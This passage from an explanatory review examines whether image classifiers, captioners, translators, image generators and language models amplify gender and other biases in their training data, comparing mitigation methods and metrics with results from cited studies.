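*Counting Worlds Branching Time Semantics for post-hoc Bias Mitigation in generative AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to generative AI. It describes checking whether a generator's outputs exceed an acceptable level of amplification, then removing some until the distribution is within the limit. Like RBA, this requires a target ratio and a batch of outputs. It can also be wasteful. If 84 of 100 generated cooks are women and the limit is 71%, a developer who only deletes images has to discard 45 of them.

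Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, change the generation process itself. Many image generators have a setting called the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt. In theory, a scale of $w$ changes the distribution of images to

$$p^w(x) \propto p(x)\, f(x)^w$$

where $f(x)$ measures how well an image fits the prompt. Suppose a generator produces 60% men for some occupation without guidance, and $f$ is 1.2 times as high for images of men. At a scale of 5, the odds of a man rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 1.2⁵, or about 3.7, and men's share rises to 79%.

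The StayFair method makes $f$ less dependent on the group. In the usual form of guidance, the generator compares its prediction for the prompt with its prediction for an empty prompt and exaggerates the difference. StayFair shifts the empty prompt along the direction between words such as "male" and "female". It then searches for the shift that gives nearly the same group shares at the lowest and highest guidance scales. The method does not require retraining text-to-image models.

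Kim and colleagues report that StayFair makes group shares steadier in several models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, without reducing image quality. It removes only the part of the bias that varies with the guidance scale, so developers have to combine it with another method to correct the bias the model has at its reference setting.

### Choosing between the methods

Hirota and colleagues also tested several of these methods in their COCO experiment. The table gives their results for ResNet-50. The ideal value in the last column is 1.

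| Method | Precision | Leakage above that of the original labels | Gender ratio with people hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.4% | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Adversarial training | 63.3% | 3.3 | – |
| Domain-independent training | 60.4% | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| Upweighting | 64.9% | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| Artificial people in every scene | 66.0% | 7.5 | 1.1 |

Adversarial training again reduced leakage most, but it lowered precision by 3 points, or by nearly 7 with a larger network, ConvNeXt-B. Domain-independent training, the most accurate method on CIFAR-10S, lowered precision by 6 points here. Upweighting, which makes some errors count more during training, reduced leakage but increased another kind of amplification, making the network favor one gender more strongly when the person wasn't visible.

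Replacing the people in every photograph gave the best overall balance, but preparing the images is laborious. Hirota and colleagues generated 30 versions of each image for each gender, then used automatic filters to keep the one that best matched the prompt while preserving the original objects and colours.

The next table lists what each main method changes, what group information it requires, and what its developers or later researchers showed it reduces.

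| Method | What it changes | Group information needed | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBA | Scores for a batch of images | Predicted gender and target ratios | Skewed ratios in final labels |
| Posterior regularisation | Probabilities for a batch of images | Predicted gender and target ratios | Skewed ratios in probabilities, and partly in final labels |
| Adversarial training | Internal features | Labels for training images | Leakage |
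| Domain-independent training | Final classifiers | Labels for training images | A→T amplification |
| Weak-feature removal | Weights in the last layer | None | Over-prediction of a class |
| Not predicting gender | The model's outputs | None | T→A amplification |
| BRIDGE | Training data | Labels for training answers | A→T amplification |
| StayFair | Guidance in an image generator | Words for the groups and their shares in sample images | Changes in group shares as guidance varies |

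For a model that must predict gender, matching the threshold is an easy first step, and RBA can then adjust individual labels if a representative batch is available. Neither method applies to a model that only recognises objects or activities, so the remaining options are to change the data or the training. Adjusting the network's size and training time may also help, but the settings that maximise accuracy are often not the ones that minimise amplification.

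Removing weak features and leaving out gender are attractive when an organisation has no group labels. But without group labels for at least a test set, nobody can check whether the gap between the groups has narrowed.

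## Does amplification occur in image captioning and machine translation?

Captioning models exaggerate some links between gender and objects, compared with the captions that people write for similar photographs. In machine translation, most of the evidence shows only stereotyped errors, such as translating a female mechanic as male. Showing amplification also requires comparing a model's output with its training data, or with human text from the same source, which few translation studies do.

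### Writing a sentence one word at a time

A captioning or translation model calculates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph or the source sentence, and $w_t$ is the word at position $t$. The model calculates new probabilities after each word until it produces an end-of-sentence marker.

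Greedy search picks the most likely word at every step. Suppose a photograph shows someone from behind, and after "a" the model gives "man" a probability of 50%, "woman" 40% and "person" 10%. Greedy search produces "man" for every such photograph, which exaggerates the majority's share just as choosing the most likely label does in classification. Sampling would produce "woman" for about 40% of them.

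Beam search keeps several unfinished sentences at each step and returns the finished sentence with the highest total probability. Suppose a captioning model gives "a man" a probability of 50% and "a woman" 40%. After "a woman", "holding an umbrella" has a probability of 50%, while the most likely continuation after "a man" is "holding a phone", at 30%. The totals are 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for the woman and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the man. Beam search returns the caption about the woman even though "a man" was the more likely start, so a strong association between two words can determine the choice of both.

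### Making gender words depend on the person

Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, built a captioning model called Equalizer that bases gender words on the person instead of the scene. They took an existing model, Show and Tell, and trained it further with two added penalties, using the COCO images that Zhao and colleagues had labelled by gender.

For the first penalty, they covered the person in each photograph. The model then has no proper evidence of gender, so the penalty is the difference between its probabilities for the two words:

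$$|\,p(\text{woman}) - p(\text{man})\,|$$

The second penalty applies to the uncovered photograph. If it shows a woman, the penalty is $p(\text{man})/p(\text{woman})$, and if it shows a man, the penalty is $p(\text{woman})/p(\text{man})$. With probabilities of 0.5 for "woman", 0.2 for "man" and 0.3 for "person", the penalty for a photograph of a woman is 0.4. The penalty depends only on this ratio, so the model can still write "person" when it is unsure.

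The test images contained about three men for every woman. The table compares Equalizer with a baseline that was trained further in the same way but without the penalties.

| | Correct gender | Wrong gender | No gender word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, baseline | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% |
| Women, Equalizer | 57.4% | 13.0% | 29.6% |
| Men, baseline | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Men, Equalizer | 59.0% | 4.6% | 36.4% |

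The overall error rate fell from 12.8% to 7.0%, and the whole drop came from photographs of women. For men, Equalizer mainly replaced correct gender words with neutral ones. On a second test set with 500 women and 500 men, errors fell from 19.3% to 8.1%. Training the baseline on equal numbers of women and men left its error rate on the first set at 12.9%.

These error rates show that the models make stereotyped mistakes, but they don't show amplification. Burns and colleagues also compared the models' word choices with human captions of the test images, which come from the same collection as the training images.

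| | Human captions | Baseline | Equalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male words for people with motorcycles | 40% | 81% | 65% |
| Female words for people with umbrellas | 40% | 64% | 56% |

Both models exaggerated both associations. Part of the excess may come from the models naming a gender where people wrote a neutral word, because the other 60% of the human captions include neutral descriptions as well as mentions of the other gender. The human captions are also an imperfect standard, since annotators sometimes wrote "man" for a snowboarder whose gender was not visible.

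In kitchen scenes, the baseline weakened the association with women instead of exaggerating it. Human captions of these scenes mentioned about 95 women for every 100 men, a high ratio for a collection with three times as many men as women. The baseline's captions mentioned only 59 women per 100 men, which is closer to the collection's overall ratio, while Equalizer's mentioned 100.

### Equalizer's side effect

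A caption can name the right gender and still describe the person in a stereotyped way. Wang and Russakovsky found that Equalizer reduced T→A amplification in some images but increased A→T amplification for certain objects. In one example, the baseline caption described a man and a baby elephant standing in water. Equalizer's caption correctly changed the man to a woman but described her as wearing a bikini.

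The two penalties apply only to the words "man" and "woman". They make the model more confident in the gender word, and each later word depends on the words before it. If "woman" makes "umbrella" more likely, a model that is more confident in "woman" may also write "umbrella" more often.

The examples show how the side effect works but not how common it is. Wang and Russakovsky suggest replacing "man" and "woman" with "person" where the application allows it.

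### Guessing gender after hiding the gender words

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, measured bias in the parts of a caption other than its gendered words. Their metric, Leakage for Image Captioning (LIC), adapts the leakage test used on balanced data sets. They replaced words such as "woman" and "he" with a blank, then trained one classifier to predict gender from human captions and another to predict it from a model's captions.

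A correct guess scores the classifier's confidence in it, and a wrong guess scores zero. The amplification is the difference between the two averages:

$$\text{LIC} = \text{LIC}_M - \text{LIC}_D$$

$\text{LIC}_M$ is the average for the model's captions, and $\text{LIC}_D$ is the average for the human ones. If the captions contained no clues, a classifier would be right half the time with 50% confidence, which gives 25 on a scale of 100. The human captions scored between 38 and 40, so they reveal gender even without gender words. The nine models' captions scored between 43 and 51.

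The table shows four of the nine models. The last two columns are directional scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Wrong gender | LIC | T→A | A→T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show and Tell | 14.3% | 3.7 | 3.05 | 0.09 |
| OSCAR | 1.4% | 9.2 | 3.18 | 0.19 |
| Show and Tell, further trained | 12.9% | 7.2 | 2.08 | 0.17 |
| Equalizer | 7.7% | 11.8 | 3.05 | 0.20 |

Equalizer had the highest LIC of all nine models, although it made fewer gender errors than its baseline in the third row. OSCAR, the most accurate captioner, rarely got the gender wrong but still had a high LIC. Counting wrong gender words therefore misses much of the bias in a caption.

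LIC was positive for all nine models when the classifier used a small network trained from scratch to process the captions. With a fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, Show and Tell scored −0.8 and Equalizer 7.3. The evidence that Equalizer amplifies bias is therefore stronger than the evidence that every model does. All nine also had positive scores for skin tone, between 4.5 and 8.6, but that test set had only 220 images.

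Hirota and colleagues then hid parts of the photographs. OSCAR's captions scored 48.5 on the originals, 46.2 with the object most closely linked to gender hidden, 39.7 with the person hidden and 39.0 with both hidden. The researchers attribute the remaining gap between 39.0 and 25 to language patterns the model learned. Some of it could also come from the background, which they left visible and which contains many gender cues in COCO.

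People use more varied words than models do, so a direct comparison can understate amplification. To correct for this, Hirota and colleagues blanked out every human word that the model never used. Nair and colleagues point out that this can make "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" identical, which hides a clue to gender in the human captions. Replacing each of those words with a similar one instead raised the human score by 3 to 4 points on average, which lowered LIC by the same amount.

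### A directional metric for captions

LIC can't show whether a woman led the model to mention a knife or a knife led it to mention a woman. Nair and colleagues proposed Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning (DBAC) to separate the two:

$$\text{DBAC} = \frac{\omega_M - \omega_H}{\omega_M + \omega_H}, \qquad \omega_{A \rightarrow T} = Q\,\frac{P(t)}{P(a)}$$

$\omega_M$ measures bias in the model's captions, and $\omega_H$ measures bias in the human captions. For A→T, $Q$ is a classifier's accuracy at guessing gender from captions with the gender words hidden, $P(t)$ is how often the captions mention an object, and $P(a)$ is how common the gender is. For T→A, the classifier guesses the objects from captions with the object words hidden.

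They tested 13 captioning models. Three were not trained on COCO captions, so their differences from those captions can't count as amplification. Of the other ten, eight had positive T→A scores, between 0.06 and 0.27. All 13 models had negative A→T scores, which seems to contradict the LIC results, although both measures rely on guessing gender from masked captions.

The factor $P(t)$ may explain part of the conflict. Suppose a classifier guesses gender with 80% accuracy from both human and model captions, but an object appears in 10% of the human captions and only 5% of the model's. DBAC is then (0.05 − 0.10)/(0.05 + 0.10), or −0.33. The object appears less often in the model's captions, but its link to gender is no weaker.

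The metrics also give conflicting results for Equalizer. Its T→A score was slightly lower than Show and Tell's on DBAC (0.255 against 0.274), but higher than its own baseline's on the directional metric in the table above. Nair and colleagues compared Equalizer with a version of Show and Tell that lacked the further training, so their result mixes the effects of the training and the penalties. Both studies found more A→T bias with Equalizer, though on DBAC the score rose only from −0.44 to −0.09. This side effect is therefore better established than the reduction in T→A amplification.

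### Newer vision-language models

Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, tested six recent, openly available vision-language models, which can caption photographs, answer questions and follow examples in a prompt. In COCO captions, the error rates for men and women differed by less than 2 percentage points in every model. When the models had to continue a phrase such as "the doctor and" with "his" or "her", the gap reached 45 points in one model and 36 points in the opposite direction in another.

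A captioning model can avoid specifying gender because a caption that says "person" counts as correct. The pronoun test doesn't allow this, since it compares only "his" and "her".

Examples in the prompt also shifted the results. In a pronoun test, the model MiniCPM initially made 27.5 points more errors on women than on men. After eight examples that showed only women, it made 27.2 points more errors on men. The effect on captions was much smaller, about 2 points for the model Phi-3.5, and standard measures of caption quality did not detect it.

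Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated images of workers with hidden faces and no visible sign of gender. Three of the four models they tested almost always described the images in gender-neutral words. When the models had to label each worker "male" or "female", all four labeled 88% to 97% of the hairdressers "male", though 92% of US hairdressers are women.

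The models seem to default to "male" when the evidence is missing. Exaggerating the link between women and hairdressing would have led them to predict "female" instead. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also found that associations with women in the models' internal features often peaked in the middle layers and faded before the output.

Neither study compares outputs with training data, so neither measures amplification. The first shows differences in error, and the second shows a default towards men. The comparison is hard to make for models trained on huge web collections. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of one such collection, notes that it is difficult to separate bias in the data from bias that a captioning model adds.

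*BioPro* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a correction that aims for the same behaviour as Equalizer without retraining the model. It compares the model's internal features for pairs of artificial images that differ mainly in gender, then removes that difference from the features of photographs with only a weak gender signal. In the paper's example, LLaVA-1.5 called a skateboarder of unclear gender "a young man" before the correction and "a person" after it. Its description of a clearly visible woman did not change.

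### How search changes pronouns in translation

A translation model sometimes has to choose a gender that the source text doesn't specify. "The physician is funny" could refer to a man or a woman, but Spanish requires either "médico" or "médica".

Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, compared beam search with sampling on German-to-English translation. With the two matched on BLEU, a standard score for overlap with human translations, sampling produced "she" in 35% of the cases where the human translation used it, compared with 4% for beam search. Some of this gap may come from shorter training, because they matched the scores by training the beam-search model for just a third of one pass through the data.

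Their tests of fully trained models avoid this problem. Compared with sampling, beam search shifted pronouns towards the gender more common in the training data. Translations into English had more male pronouns, and translations into German had more uses of "sie", which they counted as female although it can also mean "they" or "you". This is the closest to amplification of the translation results here, because the shift follows the majority in the training data and the outputs differ from human translations.

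*To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024) reports that beam search favours common translation patterns in general, not only those involving gender. Compared with sampling, beam search increased the frequency of patterns most when sampling produced them about 40% to 50% of the time.

### Faster translation and gender errors

Companies often simplify translation models to make them faster. *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect on sentences that state a person's gender, such as "That physician is a funny lady!" Four commercial systems all translated "physician" in this sentence into Spanish as masculine.

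In their tests, a stereotypical sentence pairs an occupation with the gender more common in it, and an anti-stereotypical sentence pairs it with the less common gender. The speed-ups included greedy search, a simpler attention mechanism, fewer layers and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. The table gives the share of occupations with the correct gender, averaged over three training runs.

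| | Spanish, stereotypical | Spanish, anti-stereotypical | German, stereotypical | German, anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.9% | 44.2% | 67.7% | 39.7% |
| Greedy search only | 79.5% | 44.9% | 65.0% | 39.2% |
| Simpler attention only | 78.6% | 37.8% | 68.5% | 33.0% |
| Quantization only | 79.8% | 41.4% | 63.2% | 33.2% |
| Speed-ups combined | 73.1% | 34.9% | 61.0% | 23.3% |

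The combined speed-ups cut translation time by about 80%. In German, accuracy for women in stereotypically male occupations fell from 31.6% to 14.8%. This damage barely showed in BLEU, the usual measure of quality, which fell by only 2.1 points for Spanish and 2.5 for German.

Greedy search alone made little difference on the anti-stereotypical sentences. This is consistent with the results on sampling, because greedy search and beam search both look for highly probable sentences.

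The evidence that speeding up the models makes them more stereotyped is much stronger for German than for Spanish. In German, accuracy fell by 6.7 points on stereotypical sentences and by 16.4 on anti-stereotypical ones. In Spanish, it fell by 7.8 and 9.3 points, so the faster model mostly got worse at translating gender in both kinds of sentence. Some of the lost accuracy may come from translations whose gender was unclear, which Renduchintala and colleagues counted separately from wrong ones.

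"Amplification" in the paper's title means that a faster model makes more stereotyped errors than a slower one. The paper doesn't compare the translations with gender ratios in the training data.

### Correct translations lower in the list

Beam search produces a ranked list of candidate translations, but the system normally keeps only the first. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, checked whether the lower-ranked candidates contained better gender forms. They used WinoMT, a set of English sentences in which a pronoun identifies a worker's gender. Their method finds the translated word for that worker in each candidate and picks the most likely candidate in which the word's gender matches the pronoun.

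They also tried a second search that could change only the grammatical gender of words in the first translation, for example from "el médico" to "la médica". Neither method changes the trained model. The table shows gender accuracy when the program was given the worker the pronoun referred to.

| | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of 4 candidates | 60.1% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Best gender match among 4 | 66.5% | 53.9% | 52.0% |
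| First of 20 candidates | 59.0% | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| Best gender match among 20 | 74.3% | 63.5% | 59.3% |
| Best match among 20, with second search | 84.2% | 66.3% | 65.3% |

A longer list helped only when the program also checked the gender, because otherwise the system still returned the most likely translation. So the models could often produce the correct form but gave it a lower probability than the wrong one. When another language model had to work out whom the pronoun referred to, accuracy with the second search was still 81.8% for German, and BLEU hardly changed.

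These results show that choosing better among candidate translations can correct some errors, but they don't show amplification, because Saunders and colleagues did not measure how often the training texts used masculine and feminine forms for each occupation.

The correction requires knowing the right gender. In a news sentence about a politician called Calderon, nothing in the English indicated whether the German word for "who" should be masculine or feminine. The most likely translation used the masculine, and the correct feminine version was second in the list. The program could choose the feminine version only with information from earlier sentences.

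## Do image generators and language models exaggerate their training data?

Image generators and language models sometimes exaggerate the ratios in their training data, but much of the measured effect can disappear when researchers compare outputs with similar training examples. Many published claims of amplification are based on comparing a model with people or labour statistics instead of with its training data.

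### Choosing the reference ratio

An open-ended prompt has no single correct answer, unlike a photograph of a cook, which has a correct label. Many words could complete "The [blank] went on a walk", and a generated picture of a cook can show anyone. Researchers therefore have to choose a gender ratio to compare the model's output against, and their choice can change whether the model appears to exaggerate or reduce the bias in its training data.

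Suppose women make up 60% of the people in some occupation in a model's training text and 70% in the workforce. If the model writes about a woman in 65% of its stories about that occupation, it exaggerates the share of women in the text by 5 points. Its share is also 5 points below the workforce's and 15 points above an equal split.

Wang and Russakovsky used FitBERT, a program that fills in blanks using the language model BERT, to demonstrate the problem. They had it choose pronouns for sentences about occupations, and occupations for sentences with pronouns, then scored the same outputs against four references.

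| Reference ratio | T→A | A→T |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of "he" and "she" | .1368 ± .0226 | .0084 ± .0054 |
| Equal shares of "he", "she" and "they" | .0914 ± .0151 | .0056 ± .0036 |
| English Wikipedia | .0372 ± .0307 | −.0002 ± .0043 |
| US labour statistics | −.1254 ± .0026 | −.0089 ± .0054 |

Only the Wikipedia row compares BERT with text it was trained on, and Wikipedia was just one of its training sources. That row's T→A score is barely distinguishable from zero. As with balanced data, the directional formula alone gives zero when the reference is equal shares, so the first two rows presumably use an added rule for what counts as amplification.

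The model in the last row favoured "he" overall, which strengthened the association with men in some occupations and weakened the association with women in others. These changes partly cancel out in the average, so the negative scores don't show that the model is free of gender bias.

### Stable Diffusion and its captions

Stable Diffusion is an image generator trained on captioned pictures from LAION, a public collection gathered from the web, so researchers can compare its output with its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) did this for 62 occupations in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. For each occupation, they took 500 random training images whose captions mentioned it, and generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They used CLIP to classify the gender of the people in both sets, and kept only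 images with a single face and a confident classification.

They calculated amplification for each occupation as

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ is the percentage in the training images. A fall from 25% women to 10% gives 40 − 25, or 15 points of amplification. They left out occupations in which the majority switched from one gender to the other. The 2017 metric would count such a switch as a reduction, so leaving these occupations out tends to raise the average.

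The average was 12.57 points, but the prompts never stated the person's gender, while about 60% of the captions did. People also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions stated it for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Training images whose captions leave gender out, as the prompts do, can therefore be more skewed than the full set.

Seshadri and colleagues illustrate this with engineers. Women made up 25% of all the training images of engineers, 40% of those with gendered captions and 10% of the rest. The model generated 10% women, which looks like strong amplification compared with the full set but matches the share in images whose captions, like the prompt, didn't indicate gender.

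A word could also have different meanings in the training captions and the prompt. Captions with the word "president" often referred to the head of a company or association, whereas the prompt produced pictures that looked like heads of state. To reduce such differences, Seshadri and colleagues selected the 500 captions for each occupation closest in meaning and wording to the prompt.

| Captions used for the comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
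|---|---|---|
| Random captions mentioning the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Most similar captions, without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Differences between captions and prompts therefore account for about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The remaining amplification varied with the wording of the prompt. For version 1.4, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". The generated attorneys were mostly men in portrait photos and mostly women in photos "at work".

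In a further test, Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This average understates the problem because many captions state the gender, and the model followed those captions 98.4% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. They treat this test as a lower bound, since few users write prompts that match the training captions exactly.

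The earlier calculation about sampling would suggest a small remainder, because an image generator draws each picture at random. Users who ask for an engineer still see few women, whichever reference a researcher chooses. But if the skew comes from captions that omit gender mainly for men, rewriting the captions may help more than correcting the model.

### How sampling settings change the ratio

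A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in a series of steps. The sampling settings that control this process can also shift the ratio. *How I Met Your Bias* trained small generators on data with a known association, such as digits with matching background colours, or faces in which 95% of the young people were women and 95% of the old people were men. It then varied several sampling settings while keeping each trained model fixed, and measured how many of the generated images followed the association.

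The share could fall below its training-data level at low guidance scales, and it rose above that level at high ones. Increasing the number of steps could have the same effect. In one test with coloured digits, changing only the number of steps moved the share from 46% to 74%, while the digits themselves looked much the same.

For the small models, the number of steps mattered only if the program injected fresh noise along the way. This noise affected the digits' colours when it was added while the background colour was taking shape, but had almost no effect at the very beginning or end. The researchers suggest that taking few steps causes numerical errors that lead the model towards rarer images, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

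Stronger guidance doesn't strengthen every association. With ten background colours, a high guidance scale pushed the colours towards extremes such as pure red and green. Grey, the colour linked to the digit 9, disappeared from the generated 9s.

The researchers also gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps from 6 to 250. Men's share generally rose with the number of steps, ranging from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women's share varied about fourfold. Each setting produced more than 600 usable images, too many for chance to explain a difference this large.

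This result shows that the settings affect the skew, but not whether the model amplified the skew in LAION, because the researchers had no comparable ratio for lawyers in that dataset. An image quality score levelled off while men's share was still rising, which suggests that developers could reduce the skew somewhat by using fewer steps, without making the pictures noticeably worse.

If the same model can weaken or amplify an association depending on its settings, a measurement of amplification applies only to the settings used. The researchers suggest that using a very large number of steps comes closest to revealing the distribution the model has learned.

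### Language models compared with people

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that language models amplify human bias as well as reflect it. They cite five studies for the claim that biases are typically stronger in model outputs than in the training data and in the people who produced it.

Most of this evidence compares models with people or society rather than with their training data. According to the commentary, two of the five studies found psychological biases that were often larger in models than in human data. Another found that models judged speakers of African American English by stereotypes more negative than people today willingly express. *How I Met Your Bias* points out that a fourth, by Bianchi and colleagues, compared pictures from image generators with real-world statistics, which can't show whether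 a model amplified the bias in its training data or only reproduced it. The fifth study concerns judgments of character from faces.

A model can be more biased than the volunteers in an experiment without exaggerating its training text, because the text may itself be more biased than the volunteers. The text may include old documents or opinions that people would not express to a researcher. Comparing a model with volunteers can help people decide whether to let it make decisions in place of people, but it doesn't identify the source of the bias.

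The commentary also describes biases that probably don't come from the training data, such as a preference for text written by language models over text written by people. Since these biases have no counterpart in the data, they are not amplification in the sense used for imSitu and COCO.

### Language models compared with their training text

Direct comparisons are rare because, as Thaler and colleagues note, researchers have little access to the training data of commercial models. Their own study used OLMo 7B, whose developers published its training corpus. Besides finding the fall in women's average share described earlier, they measured how far each occupation was from an equal split between men and women. A 75% to 25% split, for example, is a distance of 0.25.

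The average distance was 0.25 in the corpus and 0.35 in the original model's text, so the average occupation moved from roughly a 75–25 split to an 85–15 split. This is some of the most direct evidence of amplification in a language model. But the model did not exaggerate every association. In personal care and service, where the corpus leaned towards women, the distance fell from 0.08 to 0.02, as expected from a general shift towards men.

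This comparison has the same weakness as the first one for Stable Diffusion, because the prompts were not matched to the sentences in the corpus. Thaler and colleagues also used different counting methods for the corpus and the generated text. They counted gendered words in corpus sentences that mentioned an occupation, but discarded any generated text that contained both male and female words. They did not measure how much of the increase would remain after correcting for these differences. If the correction removed two thirds of it, as it did for Stable Diffusion, the distance would have grown by only about 0.03.

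The average distance fell to 0.21 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 0.25 after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The corpus also averaged 0.25, but it associated 192 of the 220 occupations more with men, whereas the final model overrepresented women in most of them. In healthcare support, the distance rose from 0.01 in the corpus to 0.37. Comparisons therefore need to include the direction of the skew as well as the distance from equality.

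Gadhia and colleagues found a similar shift in the newer OLMo 3, whose stories featured more women after each stage of further training. The models overrepresented women relative to US labour statistics in all but the most male-dominated occupations, and this gap widened at each stage.

The differences between occupations persisted. The odds that a character was a woman were about eight times as high for secretaries as for artists, and less than a hundredth as high for carpenters as for artists. The odds can rise across occupations without changing their order. Gadhia and colleagues measured an overall increase by a factor of 3.14, which would raise an occupation with 40% women to 68% and one with 2% to only 6%.

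Sampling temperature also mattered. A low temperature makes a language model choose likely words even more often, and in this study it raised the odds that the model chose a woman. This would be expected if "woman" was already the more likely choice in most of the uncertain cases.

Both versions of OLMo in these studies have 7 billion parameters, and Gadhia and colleagues compared their version only with its fine-tuning data, not with the much larger pretraining corpus. So neither study shows how strongly the largest current models amplify the ratios in their full training data.

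### When outputs become training data

In a commentary, Marin-Llobet and colleagues warn that biases can compound from one model to the next. People copy a model's biased choices, the results enter new training data, and the next model learns from them. In a hiring experiment they cite, people working with a moderately biased system adopted its racial preferences almost exactly. This supports the first step, in which people copy the model. Whether the bias then grows depends on how the next model learns and what else is in its training data.

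The earlier formula for choosing the most likely answer shows how a ratio could grow. If women make up a share $r_t$ of the cooks in round $t$, and a share $u$ of the photographs contain no clue to gender, then

$$r_{t+1} = r_t + u(1-r_t), \qquad 1-r_t = (1-u)^t(1-r_0)$$

With $u = 0.4$, men's share shrinks by 40% in every round.

| | Original data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
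| Women's share | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Men's share | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

This calculation assumes that the model always chooses the more likely gender, that 40% of the photographs are unclear in every round, and that new data replaces all the old data. It also assumes that the new photographs themselves have the ratio the last model predicted, as they might if an image generator produced them to match.

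If a model only labels real photographs, women's share of its predictions stops at 0.80, because women still make up two thirds of the clear photographs and all the unclear ones already have the label "woman". Keeping some of the original data also limits the growth. If half of every new training set came from the original collection, the share would level off at about 0.86. A model that sampled its answers from correct probabilities would stay at 0.67.

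Taori and Hashimoto analysed a loop in which the data set grows instead of being replaced. In each round, people label $m$ new examples, the current model labels $k$ more, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. The new inputs always come from the same source as the original ones. They proved that the expected amplification can't exceed

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest expected gap between the bias in a model's outputs and the bias in the data it learned from. The guarantee requires this limit to hold however the training examples are labelled, and not to rise as the data set grows. If $\delta$ is 2 percentage points, total amplification stays below 4 points when the model labels half of the new examples, and below 10 when it labels 80% of them.

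A test of the theory used an image-recognition data set in which half of the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the model labelled as dogs had grown by only 0.8 percentage points when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 when it supplied half. Accuracy improved meanwhile because the data set was growing.

The results for imSitu were less stable. Taori and Hashimoto selected activities in which women made up 60% to 80% of the people, with an average of 70%. The first model raised this average to 90%. After 16 rounds, it had reached 97% when models supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% when they supplied half. The share of men also rose in activities associated with men. The initial gap of 20 points put the theoretical limit above 100%, too high to constrain the result.

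Most of the increase on imSitu came from the first model, before any outputs entered the training data. The loop added only 5 to 7 points to the initial 20, partly because there was little room for a further increase. A developer who measured only the growth between rounds would miss most of the increase.

A test with the language model GPT-2 shows the effect of sampling more clearly. Taori and Hashimoto had it complete sentences and counted the quotation marks it produced, since its repetitive text often contained many. Over 13 rounds, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with a form of sampling, but from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The second increase exceeded the theoretical limit, probably because the model did not meet the theorem's conditions.

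Training the beam-search model five times as long, so that it overfitted its training sentences, lowered the final average to 0.8. Similarly, the networks that fitted every training label reproduced the proportion of mislabelled cats. But the longer training also raised the beam-search model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts new text, from 32 to 599.

### Adding generated images to the training set

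Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tested the effect of replacing real training images with generated ones. They used Stable Diffusion to make a new image for each caption in COCO and in CC3M, a collection of about 3 million captioned web images. They then replaced between 20% and 100% of the originals and trained new models on the resulting datasets.

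For two captioning models, they measured LIC, the leakage score for captions, for both gender and skin tone.

| Share of generated images | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClipCap, gender | 3.6 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| ClipCap, skin tone | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Transformer, gender | 3.6 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Transformer, skin tone | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

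Only ClipCap's skin-tone score rose overall. The Transformer's gender score doubled with 20% generated images and then fell below its original value, so a study that tested only one proportion of generated images could have found either an increase or a decrease.

Models trained to match images with text gave equally mixed results. As the share of generated images grew, the gap in search accuracy widened between age groups, narrowed between men and women, and stayed about the same between skin tones. Half of the results for these models showed no clear trend.

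Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The original collections were already skewed, so similarly skewed replacements may change little. Stable Diffusion also often blurred faces, which may have made gender and age harder to learn.

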